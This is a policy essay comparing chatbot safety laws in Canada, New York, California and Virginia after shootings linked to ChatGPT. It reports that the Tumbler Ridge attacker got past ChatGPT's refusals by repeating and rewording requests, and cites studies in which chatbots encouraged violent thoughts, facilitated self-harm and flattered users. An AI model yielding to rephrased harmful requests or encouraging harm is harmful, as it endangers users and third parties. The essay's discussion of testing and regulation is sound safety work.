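General assistants are the most important case, because ChatGPT was the chatbot involved in Tumbler Ridge, Las Vegas and the Florida State University shooting. A company could argue that Article 47 exempts its assistant because it was "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency or research. The attorney general could respond with evidence about how the company trained the assistant. JCOTS notes that OpenAI reportedly trains its models to be empathetic and engaging, and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users.

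A company could also avoid Article 47 by removing one of the three features. If the virtual girlfriend app stopped asking unprompted questions about emotions, it might no longer need a crisis protocol, even though users could still tell it that they wanted to die.

Canada's definition avoids that loophole but may cover too much. A help bot that answers a lonely customer sympathetically over several visits could count as capable of simulating friendship. Cabinet can exclude systems that serve only a particular purpose, and most shop bots would probably have too few users for the law to apply. But a large retailer wouldn't know whether the law covered its bot until cabinet had written the regulations.

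California's exemption depends on how people use the bot. If a customer talks to a furniture shop's bot about his divorce every evening, the bot is arguably no longer "used only for customer service". New York's Article 48 is clearer, because it exempts a help bot that can't respond on topics outside its purpose. The shop could avoid checking customers' ages there by restricting its bot to furniture.

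The evidence favours covering general assistants. Only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used chatbots marketed for companionship, according to a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that JCOTS cites. But companion apps may be more dangerous per user. In another study that JCOTS cites, general chatbots responded appropriately to more than 80% of adolescent mental-health emergencies, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. A law limited to companion apps would cover the products that performed worst but miss most people who use AI for emotional support. Legislators could set basic crisis requirements for every chatbot and reserve stricter testing for companion apps.

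### The case for regulating chatbots directly

On 24 February 2026, the day OpenAI's safety team met ministers in Ottawa, two McGill University researchers sent the government a memo, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026). They recommended reviving parts of Bill C-63, Canada's earlier online harms bill, and extending them to chatbots. Companies would have to assess the risks of their products, publish plans for reducing them and disclose when they call the police. An independent regulator would enforce these duties.

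Owen and Hayes first argued that chatbots share many of the risks of social media but had no Canadian regulator. A law about public posts doesn't cover a chatbot that privately encourages someone to hurt himself, because nobody has posted anything. They wrote that if Canada had already created a regulator for chatbots, the government would have known companies' thresholds for calling the police without having to summon OpenAI.

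That is plausible for the general policy, but a regulator might not have known about the decision on the Tumbler Ridge account. Much depends on the details of the law. Bill C-34, for example, lets a company state that it has no referral criteria and doesn't require information about the cases it chose not to refer. In January 2026, Britain had an online safety law and a regulator, Ofcom, but Ofcom couldn't investigate the standalone Grok. This supports Owen and Hayes's demand that the law explicitly include chatbots.

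Their second argument is that a duty to call the police applies only when harm is already close. They also worry that it would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a large scale. They would rather regulate design and safety testing, which can reduce the danger earlier. They accept that OpenAI's fear of sending police to harmless young people was "not entirely unreasonable", but don't think a company should settle the question alone.

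The Tumbler Ridge case gives some support to this approach. The attacker reportedly got around ChatGPT's refusals by repeating or rewording her requests. A company could test for that weakness before release by having testers ask for help with an attack, rephrase the request 20 times and record how often the chatbot complies. Fixing it would protect against every user who tried the same method, without the company reporting anyone. Better design can therefore reduce the need for referrals, but it can't replace them, because even a chatbot that always refuses doesn't warn the people a user wants to hurt.

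JCOTS describes a 2026 study that suggests the problem extends beyond one user. Researchers examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in almost 10% of cases where users disclosed suicidal thoughts. All 19 people reported serious harm, so the rates for ordinary users are probably lower. Still, it is odd that the crisis protocols in New York and California cover self-harm but not violence.

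Owen and Hayes also reject the idea that regulating American chatbots is a trade matter. They compare it to setting safety standards for imported cars and medicines. The comparison is fair in principle, although chatbots have no agreed equivalent of the standard crash tests used for cars. The United States could still retaliate against rules that mostly affect American companies, even if Canada applied the same rules to its own.

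The memo overstates what California required at the time. It describes SB 243 as requiring age verification, but the law's extra duties applied only when a company knew that a user was a minor. SB 1119, which came later, requires companies to determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child.

### Geist's case for leaving private conversations alone

In March 2026, before the government introduced Bill C-34, Michael Geist made the opposite case in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*. He argued that Bill C-63 dealt with content that can spread to a large audience. Normally only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Geist compared it to an email, a text message or a search query and thought it deserved the same privacy.

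Bill C-63 exempted private messages and generally didn't require companies to search for harmful content. The government had added these protections after critics attacked its 2021 proposal for proactive monitoring and rapid reports to the police. Its lawyers later cited both as reasons the bill complied with the Charter. Geist feared that adding chatbots would remove these protections and restore the surveillance that the government had abandoned.

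The comparison with email is convincing for what the user writes but weaker for what the chatbot writes, because an email company only delivers messages, while ChatGPT composes its answers. If ChatGPT tells a teenager how to hide a suicide plan from his parents, his right to privacy doesn't justify letting OpenAI sell a product that does this. A regulator could test the chatbot with invented conversations, without reading anyone's messages.

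Bill C-34 partly follows Geist's advice. Its exemption for private messages covers social media and other online services but not chatbots. An exemption for private chatbot conversations would have left almost nothing to regulate. The bill keeps the rule that companies don't have to search proactively for harmful content. A chatbot can show a helpline without an employee reading the conversation.

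Geist and the McGill researchers Owen and Hayes all want companies to disclose their safety policies and how they apply them, and none of them wants to begin with compulsory reports to the police. Geist wrote that chatbot regulation has a role and should start with transparency. Owen and Hayes would let a regulator impose design duties at the same time. If the government waited for disclosures, it could write better design rules, but chatbots would go on encouraging some users to harm themselves in the meantime.

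### Free expression

Rules about a chatbot's answers may also restrict what people can read. JCOTS reports that lawyers are still debating whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech. Even if it doesn't, users may have a right to receive the information, because the Amendment also protects listeners. JCOTS thought it too early to say whether anyone would challenge state chatbot laws on these grounds.

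New York's Article 48 looks especially vulnerable. It prohibits a chatbot that is talking to a minor from presenting anything as its "personal opinions", playing a human character or implying a professional relationship. The law may prevent a chatbot from playing Hamlet for a 16-year-old's school assignment, and a tutoring bot could break it by introducing itself as a student's maths teacher. Neither use resembles the conversations that led legislators to act.

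Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. She questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a boy shows the chatbot his first short story, "this is a wonderful opening" could be encouragement or flattery. The attorney general can write regulations to clarify the law, but companies must comply from 1 January 2027.

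The Business Council of New York State warned in May that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The group represents businesses that would bear the costs, but Newsom had raised a similar concern. In October 2025, he vetoed a stricter California bill that would have kept minors from using chatbots unless companies could ensure the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. No developer can guarantee that a chatbot will never produce a particular kind of answer. Newsom feared the bill might amount to a total ban, according to the Associated Press' *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids access to AI chatbots*.

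SB 1119 reduces this problem by requiring "reasonable measures" instead of a guarantee. It targets praise that is excessive and disproportionate to the context, and it lets chatbots give children suitable information about abuse and bullying. Its supporters can also point out that children are less able than adults to recognise manipulation. But age checks affect adults too, because companies have to establish that they aren't children. Adults who refuse the checks may lose some features or have to use the children's version.

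Requiring a chatbot to show a suicidal user a helpline restricts much less speech than banning it from expressing opinions. Legislators could adopt crisis protocols and disclosure rules before courts decide whether the law can regulate a chatbot's personality.

### Would the rules soon be out of date?

Legislators have already had to revise their first attempts. California replaced part of SB 243 less than a year after enacting it and before any company had filed its first annual report. New York passed a second law 17 months after the first, with a definition broad enough to include almost any chatbot, so companies there now have to apply two definitions.

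The technology also changes faster than researchers can measure its effects. JCOTS notes that the same chatbot can behave very differently after two years, so older findings may no longer apply. A two-hour daily limit makes sense for an app that keeps a teenager talking, but it is less useful for an AI agent that can work for hours after a single instruction and might help someone plan an attack without a long conversation.

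Frequent amendments don't necessarily mean a law has failed. California's second law added risk assessments, time limits and audits. Legislators who wait for the technology to settle could wait indefinitely. A statute will last longer if it sets the goal, such as referring suicidal users to a person who can help, and lets a regulator update the methods. The drawback is uncertainty for companies, which don't yet know what many of the rules under Bill C-34 will be.

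### Could other laws do the same job?

Some existing laws apply to chatbots without defining them. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Levy. Pennsylvania's medical board didn't need a chatbot statute to sue the company behind Character.AI over "Emilie", a chatbot that JCOTS says had presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

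Product liability law is similarly flexible, because it lets an injured person argue that a company sold a defective product, whatever the technology. The threat of large damages can encourage safer design before anyone is hurt. But courts usually consider a defect only after someone has suffered harm, and a family may struggle to prove that the chatbot caused it. The Tumbler Ridge cases may take years to show whether existing law is adequate. With a specific rule, the company knows in advance what it must do, and the family can point to what the company failed to do. SB 243 and SB 1119 combine the two approaches by setting duties and letting injured people sue.

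Privacy law can limit what a company stores about a teenager or sends to the police, but it doesn't require a chatbot to respond well to a suicidal message. General AI laws also leave gaps, because those in force mostly concern catastrophic risks or high-risk uses such as hiring.

Existing laws are a good reason not to regulate every aspect of a chatbot separately. But none of them clearly requires a crisis protocol, so they are little reason to oppose requiring one.

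### Virginia's middle course

JCOTS wrote its report after Virginia's legislature asked it to study two chatbot bills. The report concludes that legislators shouldn't try to separate companion chatbots from general ones, because the risks come from the underlying technology and from features that both share. It recommends that legislation cover all AI chatbots and focus on those features.

Under its proposals, every chatbot would have a crisis protocol for self-harm, suicide and violence. The default version would flatter users less, avoid imitating a person and remind users every two hours to take a break. Adults could create an account to choose a more intimate version. This would preserve more freedom than New York's bans and help adults as well as children.

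The report also suggests a better way to exempt low-risk products. A company could earn an exemption by demonstrating its safeguards, or by limiting the chatbot so that it can't hold long conversations or remember earlier ones. The furniture shop could qualify through such limits, regardless of what it calls its bot.

For transparency, companies would file a risk assessment with the state's mental-health department and report harmful incidents to it and the health department. Those reports could include the number and circumstances of crisis referrals, and cases where the chatbot responded badly. These details would be more informative than SB 243's count, because officials could compare the referrals with known failures. JCOTS would review the data after a year and recommend changes to the law.

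The plan's weakest part is its evidence for particular design rules. JCOTS acknowledges having little proof that individual features cause harm across the population. Follow-up questions can keep a vulnerable person talking for hours, but they can also help a student learn. A break after two hours seems sensible, but nobody knows whether it prevents more harm than a break after one hour or three. This uncertainty is a reason to begin with adjustable defaults and collect data before banning features.

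JCOTS also hopes to regulate design instead of content, but the two are hard to separate in a chatbot. A button that hides the exit is clearly design, but flattery consists of words, so a court may treat a rule against it as a restriction on speech even if the law defines flattery as a design feature. Rules about memory, time limits and how easily users can leave a conversation should be easier to defend.

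Enforcement is a more immediate problem. JCOTS says that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law, and that state attorneys general often lack the resources for this work. Unless the legislature pays for specialists, companies could file risk assessments that nobody in the state government is qualified to check.
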